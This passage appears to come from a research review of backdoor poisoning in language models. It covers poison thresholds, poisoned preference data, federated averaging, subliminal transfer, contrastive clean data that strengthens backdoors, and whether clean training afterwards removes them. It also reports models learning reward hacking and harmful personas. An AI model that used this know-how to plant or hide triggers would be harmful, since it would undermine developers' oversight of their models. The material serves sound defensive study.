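| 55% to 65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Over 65% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

That last claim is too strong. Installation does become more common as the poisoning rate rises, apart from one dip that could easily be due to chance. But we would expect this even if only the number of poisoned examples mattered. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with a higher poisoning rate also tended to have more poisoned examples.

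Comparing small datasets with large ones gives better evidence. A poisoning rate of almost 50% wasn't enough when the dataset was small and contained fewer than 750 poisoned examples, yet almost half of the runs with rates between 25% and 35% succeeded. This wouldn't happen if a fixed rate were sufficient. About 1,000 poisoned examples were enough alongside 3,181 clean ones. At the same rate, about 250 would have been enough alongside 795 clean ones, but the attack needed at least 750.

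Even this comparison is flawed, because the team trained for two passes through every dataset, so larger datasets also got more training steps. With 32 examples per step, 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples take about 97 steps, while 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples take about 261. At these rates, almost every step includes some poisoned examples. Some of the small datasets may have failed because training was too short rather than because they had too few distinct poisoned examples. Training on each dataset for the same number of steps would distinguish between these explanations.

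Chance also played a large part. At 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The attack starts to work at roughly a thousand poisoned examples, but even twice that number doesn't guarantee success. The clean data also kept the backdoor from firing without its trigger.

### A separate threshold for each attack

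A thousand examples is about twenty times the number that Tan and colleagues needed. Far fewer were enough in a small study of adapters, which are sets of extra parameters that people train and share without changing the original model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to classify prompts as attacks or harmless, and planted a backdoor that makes them label attacks containing the trigger as harmless. With 546 clean examples and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked 31% of the time with 15 poisoned examples and 92% with 23. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, 15 or fewer were enough. Lelle never varied the clean data, so the study isn't evidence about dilution, but it adds another threshold to compare.

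| Model | Backdoor behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | Clean data, or dataset size | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Lelle) | Labels an attack harmless | 15 or fewer | 546 clean | Success near its maximum |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (Lelle) | Labels an attack harmless | About 23 | 546 clean | Over 90% success |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Souly and colleagues) | Answers harmful requests | About 30 to 34, by the fitted formula | Datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 | 80% success |
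| Llama 1B and 8B (Tan and colleagues) | Agrees to harmful requests | About 50 | Datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 | Success levels off |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Switches to German | 50 to 90 | Datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 80% success |
| Qwen3 4B (*SilentCall*) | Runs a hidden command | About 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean | Over 90% success becomes common |

The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 60, so the number is constant only within a given setup. In Lelle's experiments with 25 poisoned examples, halving the adapter's rank, which limits how complex a change the adapter can make, cut the success rate from 100% to 53%. Switching instead to a trigger built from common words cut it to 79%.

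The figures also aren't directly comparable, because Souly and colleagues used each example once, while Lelle repeated them. Lelle trained for 200 steps of 16 examples, so each example came up between five and six times, and 23 poisoned examples meant about 130 exposures to poison. Measured in exposures, the smallest threshold for the 1.5-billion-parameter adapter is higher than the threshold for switching GPT-3.5-turbo to German.

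### Poisoned preferences

The strongest evidence that the poisoned share of the data might matter comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

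In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned a public dataset of about 42,500 such comparisons. They added a trigger to some prompts and swapped their preferred and rejected answers, so that the reward model would favour harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from about 75% to 44%, which is worse than guessing.

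The chat model was much harder to poison. At both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. That is roughly 2,100 comparisons, ten times as many as it took to poison the reward model and far more than most attacks on supervised fine-tuning used.

The dataset was the same size in every run, so a threshold of 2,100 poisoned comparisons describes this result as well as the 5% that people often cite. Rando and Tramèr tried once to tell the two apart. At a rate of 3%, they ran the reinforcement learning stage for two passes instead of one, so the chat model was trained on about 2,550 poisoned prompts, more than in a single pass at 5%. The attack now worked, but less well than at 5%. They took this as a sign that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts.

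This is suggestive at best. The two-pass run repeated about 1,280 prompts, while the run at 5% had about 2,100 different ones, and a model may learn less from a repeated prompt than from a new one. The reward model was also still right on 38% of triggered comparisons at 3% poison, compared with 28% at 5%, and a second pass of reinforcement learning doesn't correct that difference.

A reward model could plausibly still make the share of poisoned data matter. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker writes the answer that the model learns to imitate. In RLHF, the chat model learns the backdoor only if a triggered prompt comes up during reinforcement learning, the chat model writes a harmful answer to it, and the reward model scores that answer highly enough to outweigh a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

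Suppose the developer draws 40,000 prompts for this stage at random from the preference data. If 5% of the data contains the trigger, the chat model is trained on about 2,000 triggered prompts. If the developer makes the dataset ten times larger by adding clean comparisons but still draws only 40,000 prompts, that number falls to about 200. The dataset contains as much poison as before, but most of it never reaches the chat model. This protection depends on the fixed limit, because a developer who used the whole enlarged dataset would still use every poisoned prompt.

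Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason. Human annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate many errors in its data, and it may also tolerate a small share of deliberate ones. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation by adding clean comparisons to a preference dataset while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed.

Later work confirms that planting a backdoor through preference data is difficult, but shows that it gets easier when an attacker can poison more than one training stage. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 gave a success rate above 90% before any preference training, in line with the other fine-tuning studies. But the attack through a reward model failed when only the preference data was poisoned, even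 at a rate of 5%.

That is a stricter result than Rando and Tramèr's. One possible reason is that Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the earlier supervised stage, although they report that the attack doesn't depend on it. In Sanderson and colleagues' runs, clean preference training reduced a backdoor from the supervised stage to almost nothing, and poisoned preferences did little alone, but poisoning both stages worked.

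Sanderson and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on the comparisons without a reward model. On their smallest model, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when 2% of the comparisons were poisoned. When they also put about 22 poisoned examples in the supervised stage, poisoning 1% or less of the comparisons gave nearly the same result. This supports the idea that the reward model helps protect RLHF.

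It can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also has a gap between learning a preference and acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. A Pythia model gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned comparisons before training and 98.7% afterwards. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Yet the models produced the attacker's behaviour much less often on new prompts. A possible reason is that DPO rewards a difference in probability between two answers. A model can create that difference by making the rejected answer extremely improbable while the preferred one stays very improbable, in which case it is unlikely to write either.

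### Averaging over many contributors

In federated tuning, clean data dilutes poison more directly. Several organisations, called clients, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send only the parameter changes to a server. The server averages the changes and sends the updated model back, and the cycle repeats. If one of ten clients has poisoned data, averaging reduces the changes that client contributes towards the backdoor to a tenth of their original size. If 90 clean clients join, averaging reduces them to a hundredth.

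Adding clean clients weakens the poison's contribution in every round without adding training steps. Adding clean examples to a single dataset usually does add steps, and the steps that contain poison affect the model about as strongly as before.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested poisoning under this kind of averaging, using ten clients, 100 rounds and two open models with 7 billion parameters. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 1% when one client's dataset was 10% poison, but rose above 60% when four clients had such datasets. The researchers also estimated the strength of the backdoor's direction relative to the rest of the averaged update. This relative strength grew roughly in proportion to the share of affected clients until that share reached half.

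Spreading the poison evenly helped the attacker. With 2% poison in every client's data, the success rate exceeded 70%, and from 6% it levelled off near 95%. If the clients hold equal amounts of data, the four-client attack used 4% poison overall, so the even spread was more effective with half as much poison.

These runs can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would stop working as clean clients join, because there were always ten clients. The backdoor failed when only one client was affected, as we would expect if averaging diluted the poison, but that run also had the least poison. Each client also trained on its data once per round, so a model could be trained on the same poisoned example 100 times, far more than in the other fine-tuning experiments.

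Besides averaging, a server can protect itself by looking for unusual updates. Two methods that do this kept the backdoor's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. They failed once most clients had it, because updates with the backdoor no longer looked unusual.

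## Can adding clean data make a backdoor stronger?

It can, if the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones in everything except the trigger and the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves. When they added such "contrastive" clean data to the same poison, the models acquired a working backdoor. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy supposedly strengthens it. The effect is stronger than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where clean data only failed to weaken the backdoor.

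### Subliminal learning

The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait writes training data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on this data picks up the trait anyway. In the best-known example, the researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. After fine-tuning on these lists, the student favours owls too.

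The trait passes most reliably between models that started out identical. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace this to the model's activations, the values it computes internally while processing text. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. This changes which animal the teacher names and, as a side effect, slightly alters which numbers it writes. Fine-tuning on those numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction, so its answers about animals change too. Other models represent the same concept differently, so training them on the numbers transfers little of the trait. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

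The signal is faint, and according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. A few thousand poisoned lists might therefore have no effect because there are too few, so a convincing experiment has to rule out that explanation.

Backdoors can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Clarke and colleagues started from a teacher without a backdoor and put the trigger in the training prompts instead.

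### German answers from lists of numbers

Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, instructed to answer only in German. It continued number lists for users who gave a particular first name, the trigger. The team kept only correctly formatted lists of five to ten numbers and dropped any containing numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 or 666. Each poisoned example therefore had the trigger in the request and no German in the reply. The same model without the German instruction wrote the clean lists, for users who gave another name or none.

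The team fine-tuned the student, another copy of the original model, for ten passes through the data. They then asked it ten everyday questions, such as how it was doing today, and counted the answers in German.

After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the student never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists cut the poisoned share of the data from 100% to less than 5%, but the student then answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger name appeared, and never when it didn't. Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model with 4 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The backdoor's success rate rose from 0% with 15,000 poisoned lists alone to 98.7% with the largest amount of clean data.

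Adding data also adds training steps, so the clean lists might have strengthened the backdoor only by prolonging training. To test this, the team trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took. The model still gave no German answers. They also tried 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, in case 5,000 were too few. At most 4% of the answers were in German, and the trigger name produced them about as often as names that never appeared in training. Repetition doesn't explain the result either, since a single pass through 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists produced German answers 84% of the time.

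In another series, the team fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share of poison. The rate was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and returned to 0% when every list was poisoned. A repeat with newly generated lists gave 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 46% with 35% poison, so the rise and fall is better established than the position of the peak. Each clean list in this series replaces a poisoned one, so the backdoor gets stronger between 100% and 30% poison even though 21,000 poisoned lists are removed.

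A developer who tested a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that it was harmless, even though the same data could create a backdoor as part of a larger training set.

The number of poisoned lists still matters. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B. The backdoor's peak success rate during training averaged 21% with 500 poisoned lists and 78% with 1,500. Gemma produced no German answers with 750 poisoned lists among 30,000, but its rate of German answers reached 92% with 2,500 among 100,000, even though 2.5% of the lists were poisoned in both datasets. The 92% comes from a single run that also had more training steps, but the poisoning rate alone doesn't determine the outcome.

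### Birds, reward hacking and handwritten digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual way to transmit a trait, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the same effect in three settings that don't involve it.

| Setting | Poisoned examples | Poison alone | With clean data | With clean data, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers from number lists | 5,000 | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona from bird names | 600 | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
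| Harmful answers from reward hacking | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The bird experiment builds on a finding by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names from an 1838 book that are no longer used, and the model began to write as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues put the trigger name in front of such requests. For clean data, they used the same requests with other names in front, answered with bird names from the book that are still used. Adding 20,000 of these clean examples to 600 poisoned ones raised Qwen3-8B's share of 19th-century answers from 8.1% to 71.9%.

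That share is probably too high, because a language model scored the answers leniently. When one of the researchers checked 220 Gemma answers it had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others contained scattered archaic phrases. These phrases also appeared only after the trigger name, so the backdoor is real even if the persona is less consistent than that share suggests.

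Reward hacking means satisfying the stated test of a task without doing the task well, for example by filling a definition with technical terms because the user said they would count the terms. Developers sometimes train on such examples under an inoculation prompt, which is an explicit instruction to behave badly in this way. They hope the model will then behave well when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues used the inoculation prompt as the trigger. Their clean examples were answers the model gave, before this training, to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

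All of these training sets had 970 examples, and training took the same number of steps each time. When every example was poisoned, the model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were poisoned, the share rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the assistant prompt. This setting showed the smallest effect of the four and is the closest to what developers do. The team reports each run at its worst point, which raises the figures slightly.

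The team first trained the digit classifier, a small network, to read handwritten digits correctly. They then fine-tuned it on images of 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled as 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They tested whether the patch would also make the network read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. It did so 9.8% of the time after training on 500 poisoned images and no clean images of 0 to 4. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. The backdoor spread further even though the network saw each poisoned image less often, about 8 times instead of about 38, since every run took 1,500 steps.

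### What the clean data has to contain

The effect depends on how closely the clean data matches the poisoned data. In each setting, Clarke and colleagues replaced the matching examples with ordinary instruction data, such as general questions or programming tasks with helpful answers.

| Setting | Clean data | Rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| German, 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 other examples | Number lists | 33.6% |
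| | Half number lists, half general instructions | 10.4% or 28.4%, depending on who wrote the answers |
| | General instructions only | 0% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% |
| | Old names still in use | 39.8% |
| | General instructions | At most 0.5% |
| Reward hacking, 20% poison | The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| | General instructions | 9.7% |
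| | Programming tasks | 8.8% |
| | School mathematics problems | 6.0% |

Unrelated data did not strengthen the German and bird backdoors. In the reward-hacking setting, general instructions still raised the rate from 6.7% to 9.7%, possibly because the reward-hacking tasks are varied short requests, much like those in an instruction dataset, so the "unrelated" data is partly related. The digit experiment shows that the added data has to be a close match. Adding 9,000 more correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, instead of clean images of 0 to 4, lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%.

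It also matters which model writes the clean lists. In an experiment with a teacher that gives harmful answers only to the trigger name, the student's rate of harmful answers peaked at 74.6% when the same teacher wrote the clean lists, and at 33.6% when the original model did. Clean and triggered lists from the same teacher presumably differ in fewer ways apart from the trigger, which makes the contrast between them clearer.

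The trigger is also necessary. When the team removed the names from both the poisoned and the clean lists, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine versions of the experiment they tested, including ones that had exceeded 90% with the names. Without the names, nothing in the prompts separates the poisoned lists from the clean ones.

These results may explain why Souly and colleagues did not see the backdoor get stronger in their fine-tuning runs. The clean data they added was ordinary instructions rather than refusals, which are the clean examples most like their poison.

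### Where dilution returns

Clean data weakens the backdoor again when the poison becomes very sparse. Clarke and colleagues normally trained on batches of 128 lists. With 500 poisoned and 25,000 clean lists, a batch contained 2.5 poisoned lists on average, and the German rate in two runs peaked at 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, the average fell to about 0.3, and the rate peaked at 0% and 2%.

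Changing the batch size has a similar effect. The team combined 500 poisoned lists with 100,000 clean ones and trained on batches of 16, 32 or 64. All nine runs stayed at 0%, although they took more training steps than runs with larger batches. With batches of 256, which contained 1.27 poisoned lists on average, three runs peaked at 24%, 2% and 24%.

One poisoned example per batch isn't a sharp threshold, though. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate peaked between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data up to 400,000 lists, where batches averaged fewer than 0.5 poisoned lists. Results near the threshold are also noisy. For 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists in batches of 128, three sets of runs gave average peaks of 21%, 10% and 3%.

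The limit doesn't seem to apply to pretraining either, since Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked even though most batches contained none of them. This is probably because those documents contained the gibberish the model was meant to produce, whereas a number list contains only a faint trace of German.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain their findings with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data alone don't show which one the trait belongs to. Fine-tuning favours small changes to the original model. Because the task is a much larger part of the input than a single name, a smaller change can link the trait to the task. But the team tests the student on everyday questions, which don't involve number lists, so this link produces no German. Adding clean lists gives the student examples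 of the task without the trait. A link between the trait and the task then no longer fits the data, which leaves only the trigger to link the trait to.

To put this in numbers, let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned data. Let b_task be the part that the student links to the task, and b_trig the part that it links to the trigger. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients, chooses these two values to minimize

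n_p·(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones.
- q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones in task and format.
- a is the penalty on linking the trait to the task. It has the same effect as a extra examples that contain the task but not the trait.
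- c is the penalty on linking the trait to the trigger, and works like c extra examples that contain the trigger but not the trait. Because a name is a weak feature, c is much larger than a.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each part is zero, which gives two equations:

c·b_trig = n_p·(θ − b_task − b_trig)

(a + q·n_c)·b_task = n_p·(θ − b_task − b_trig)

The right-hand sides are equal, so b_task = c·b_trig/(a + q·n_c). By the first equation, the part of the trait that the student fails to learn, θ − b_task − b_trig, equals c·b_trig/n_p. Adding the three parts together gives

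θ = b_trig·(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that ends up linked to the trigger, or b_trig/θ:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. With 100,000 matching clean examples (q = 1), the last term shrinks from 30 to 1,500/100,050, or 0.015, and L rises to 1/1.315, or about 76%.

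| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 1 | 21% |

The 76% is close to the observed 72% only by coincidence, because the team picked the constants for illustration and L isn't a rate of German answers. The important result is the pattern, in which neither more poison alone nor unrelated clean data helps, and with too little poison, no amount of clean data can raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p).

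Measurements inside the students provide some support for the idea that poison alone links the trait weakly to everything, while the mixture links it strongly to the trigger. The instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's activations by 736 units at one of its last layers. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, activations shifted slightly in the same direction on every kind of prompt, by 100 units with the trigger name and 51 with other names. In a student trained on the mixture, they shifted 600 units in that direction with the trigger name, and almost at right angles to that direction with other names.

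The model also fails to explain several results. The formula predicts that poisoned data alone will fail in any amount, but without clean data, Gemma's German rate reached 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists and 100% with 200,000. Qwen3-8B also learned the backdoor from 30,000 poisoned lists alone when the team added the trigger name to the prompts after the teacher had written its replies. In the experiment with the harmful teacher, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,300 clean lists gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave 26%, even though the formula predicts a higher value for the larger dataset. The formula also doesn't include batches, so it can't account for the return of dilution.

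The position of the peak is another problem. For a dataset of fixed size, L is highest when the poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q). Clean lists that answer the same kind of prompt without the trigger should have q close to 1, so the peak should be near 50%, but the team observed it at 30% to 35%. This mismatch is mild because the predicted curve is nearly flat in that range. In the bird experiment, the best mixtures contained only 2% to 15% poison. That would require q to be about 0.03 or less, which is hard to believe when the examples make the same requests and also answer with a bird's name.

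A more basic problem is that the formula assumes everyday questions have nothing in common with the training task. Taken literally, this rules out ordinary subliminal learning, where there is no trigger and a student trained on number lists still names owls. The formula may also be wrong about the penalty. It predicts that a stronger penalty raises both a and c, and that doubling it lowers L in the main example from 76% to 61%. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that well-chosen penalties made ordinary subliminal learning stronger. Its experiments had no trigger, so they don't test the formula directly, but they suggest that the formula misses something about how these traits spread.

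### When clean data weakens or narrows a trait

Other studies found that clean data limits what a model learns from poison. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards understanding subliminal learning*, tested subliminal learning without a trigger. Clarke and colleagues report that the trait almost stopped passing to the student in these tests when 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar test in which unbiased number lists replaced part of a set of 10,000 biased ones. The students' preference for the teacher's animal weakened as the share of unbiased lists grew.

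The regression model is consistent with this. Without a trigger, b_trig drops out, and the student links a fraction n_p/(n_p + a + q·n_c) of the trait to the task. For closely matching clean data, this fraction is nearly the same as the poisoning rate. Contrastive clean data therefore dilutes a trait that has no trigger but strengthens one that does, because the student can use the trigger to fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

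Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger, and it gave harmful answers to 19% to 25% of unrelated questions. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions brought this down to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model. But when the 1,500 examples carried a trigger, the model gave harmful answers 49% to 54% of the time with the trigger and at most 5.4% without it, even with the same 30,000 instructions added. This poison was potent by itself, and the team found no case in which it needed clean data to work.

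Clean data can also confine a behaviour to its trigger. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous questions, each with the same unusual formatting instruction and an answer that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After training on these examples alone, the model took on Hitler's persona even when a prompt lacked the instruction. When they added 3,000 benign examples that the model had written itself, it took on the persona only when a prompt contained the instruction. Similarly, *SilentCall* reports that its command-running backdoor stayed tied to the trigger only when there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones.

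In the digit classifier, clean data both strengthened and narrowed the backdoor in the same training runs. The patch almost always made the network read the digits 0 to 4, which the team had poisoned, as a 7, with or without clean data. But without clean data, the network also misread 83.5% of those digits when they had no patch. Adding clean images removed these errors and also spread the backdoor to the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9.

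A trigger can arise even if nobody plants one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, so the clean data seemed to have solved the problem.

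The harmful behaviour returned when an instruction asked for the answer in the form of code. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers 25.0% of the time after training on 90% insecure code and 22.3% of the time after training on 20%, so cutting the share of insecure code barely reduced the behaviour. For GPT-4.1, the same cut lowered the rate from 43.3% to 31.2%. On some individual questions, harmful answers were most common at intermediate shares of insecure code, much as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

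Dubiński and colleagues also tried clean data that closely matched the bad data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, but when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, it gave harmful answers to three of them at rates of 1.4% to 8.7%. In these experiments, the bad data worked by itself, and the clean data determined where the behaviour appeared. Only Clarke and colleagues report poison that needs clean data to work at all.

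### How far the finding extends

Clarke and colleagues' evidence comes from the digit classifier and two language models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They didn't test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of a larger model. They wrote the poison themselves and used the same first name as the trigger in most experiments. They tried near-miss triggers only in the reward-hacking setting, so similar names might also set off the other backdoors.

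Almost all the runs trained adapters instead of the whole model. This matters because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, the usual type of adapter. To test this, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned all of Gemma's parameters in nine runs. All nine learned to answer the trigger name in German, but six later lost the behaviour completely, while none of the nine comparable adapter runs did. Feng and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning can transmit a trait, although it took far more data. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly.

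The effect of the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, is less settled. With plain gradient descent, the simplest such rule, Clarke and colleagues' student models never answered in German. This agrees with Blank and colleagues, who argue that subliminal learning needs an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. But Feng and colleagues transmitted a trait with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate and 100,000 different examples. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their runs with this optimizer may have been too short.

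## Does clean training afterwards wash a backdoor out?

Clean training can remove a backdoor, but the effect varies widely. In continued pretraining, a backdoor faded slowly over billions of tokens of clean text, while in one set of fine-tuning runs it almost disappeared. Backdoors designed to last survived two rounds of clean fine-tuning nearly intact.

If a model loses part of a backdoor while training on a mix of clean and poisoned data, later poisoned examples can restore it, but nothing restores it once training continues on clean data alone.

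If documents arrive in random order during pretraining, very little of the clean text comes after the last poisoned document. With 250 poisoned documents, an average of 1/251 of the corpus follows the last one, or about a billion tokens for the 13B model in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments. Whether clean training washes out a backdoor therefore matters mostly when training moves to a new stage, or when someone downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it.

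The type of clean data matters too, because corrective data works much faster than neutral data such as ordinary web text.

### A slow fade in continued pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of neutral data on the language-switching backdoor in Pythia 6.9B. They started from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and trained it on three mixtures of poisoned and clean data until the trigger worked almost every time. Then they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

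The success rate fell slowly after all three mixtures, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The mixtures differed in how much poison each poisoned batch contained and how often such batches came. With only three cases to compare, the team doesn't say which of these differences makes a backdoor last. It's also unclear whether a backdoor planted halfway through pretraining would survive to the end, because 1,700 steps is only about 2% of the pretraining Pythia had left at that point.

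In a second test, the team took the checkpoint from step 142,000, trained it on five batches of pure poison, and then ran the roughly 995 clean steps left in Pythia's schedule. That is about 5,100 poisoned samples followed by a million clean ones. The success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps t:

success rate ≈ A − B × log t

On such a curve, every tenfold increase in clean training removes the same number of percentage points. Matching the drop between steps 100 and 1,000 would take another 9,000 steps, or 19 billion tokens. The curve can't hold forever, since it eventually drops below zero, and the data cover fewer than 1,000 steps. But if it holds for a while, most of the benefit of clean training comes early, and each further percentage point takes more training to remove.

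Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German on near-miss triggers. During the clean steps, this error disappeared much faster than the response to the real trigger. The backdoor became weaker but harder to find by accident, and Souly and colleagues note that this gives an attacker a reason to poison early. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have exposed the backdoor either, since after the clean steps the model scored within about one percentage point of the original on all seven the team compared.

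Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, try to use this decay as a defence. In their setup, a model's owner assigns training steps one at a time to outside contributors, some of them malicious. An attacker needs τ poisoned steps to plant the backdoor, which then stays above a chosen success rate for π clean steps. If each step goes to a malicious contributor with probability p, and clean steps in between don't undo partial progress, planting takes τ/p steps on average, or 50 steps when τ = 5 and p = 10%.

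Their proof that the attack eventually fails also requires the owner to audit some of the steps and penalize cheats, so it doesn't show that clean training alone defeats the attack. It assumes that attackers don't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps, and the backdoor wouldn't decay. A fixed lifespan π is also a simplification, because a backdoor that has dropped below the threshold may still work some of the time.

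### Poison at the start or the end of fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they changed the order of the data in their Llama experiments, where the backdoor unlocks harmful answers. They put all the poisoned examples and the matching refusals first, followed by the ordinary instructions. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

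The same amount of clean data made little difference when the team shuffled the poison into it, so the poison count alone doesn't determine the outcome. If an attacker can't control the order of the training data, the poison is still most plausibly spread evenly through it.

When the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, 100 or more made the attack work very well, as one would expect with no clean data to follow. Surprisingly, 20 examples were not enough at the end, though they were enough at the start. The clean fine-tuning beforehand must have made the backdoor harder to learn, even though clean fine-tuning didn't fully remove an existing one. Consistent with this, the attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 than in datasets of 10,000, where more clean training came first.

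The team has no good explanation and suggests only that clean fine-tuning moves the parameters to a place from which the behaviour is harder to reach. The evidence for the 20-example result is also mixed, because a caption in the same paper describes poison placed first as "mostly ineffective". When the learning rate declined during fine-tuning, poison at the end hardly worked, presumably because the last steps were too small to teach the model much.

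### Why the two settings might differ

The Pythia backdoor weakened but survived a million clean samples, while the Llama backdoor was nearly gone after 100,000. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Pythia, poisoned near the end of pretraining | Llama, poisoned at the start of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
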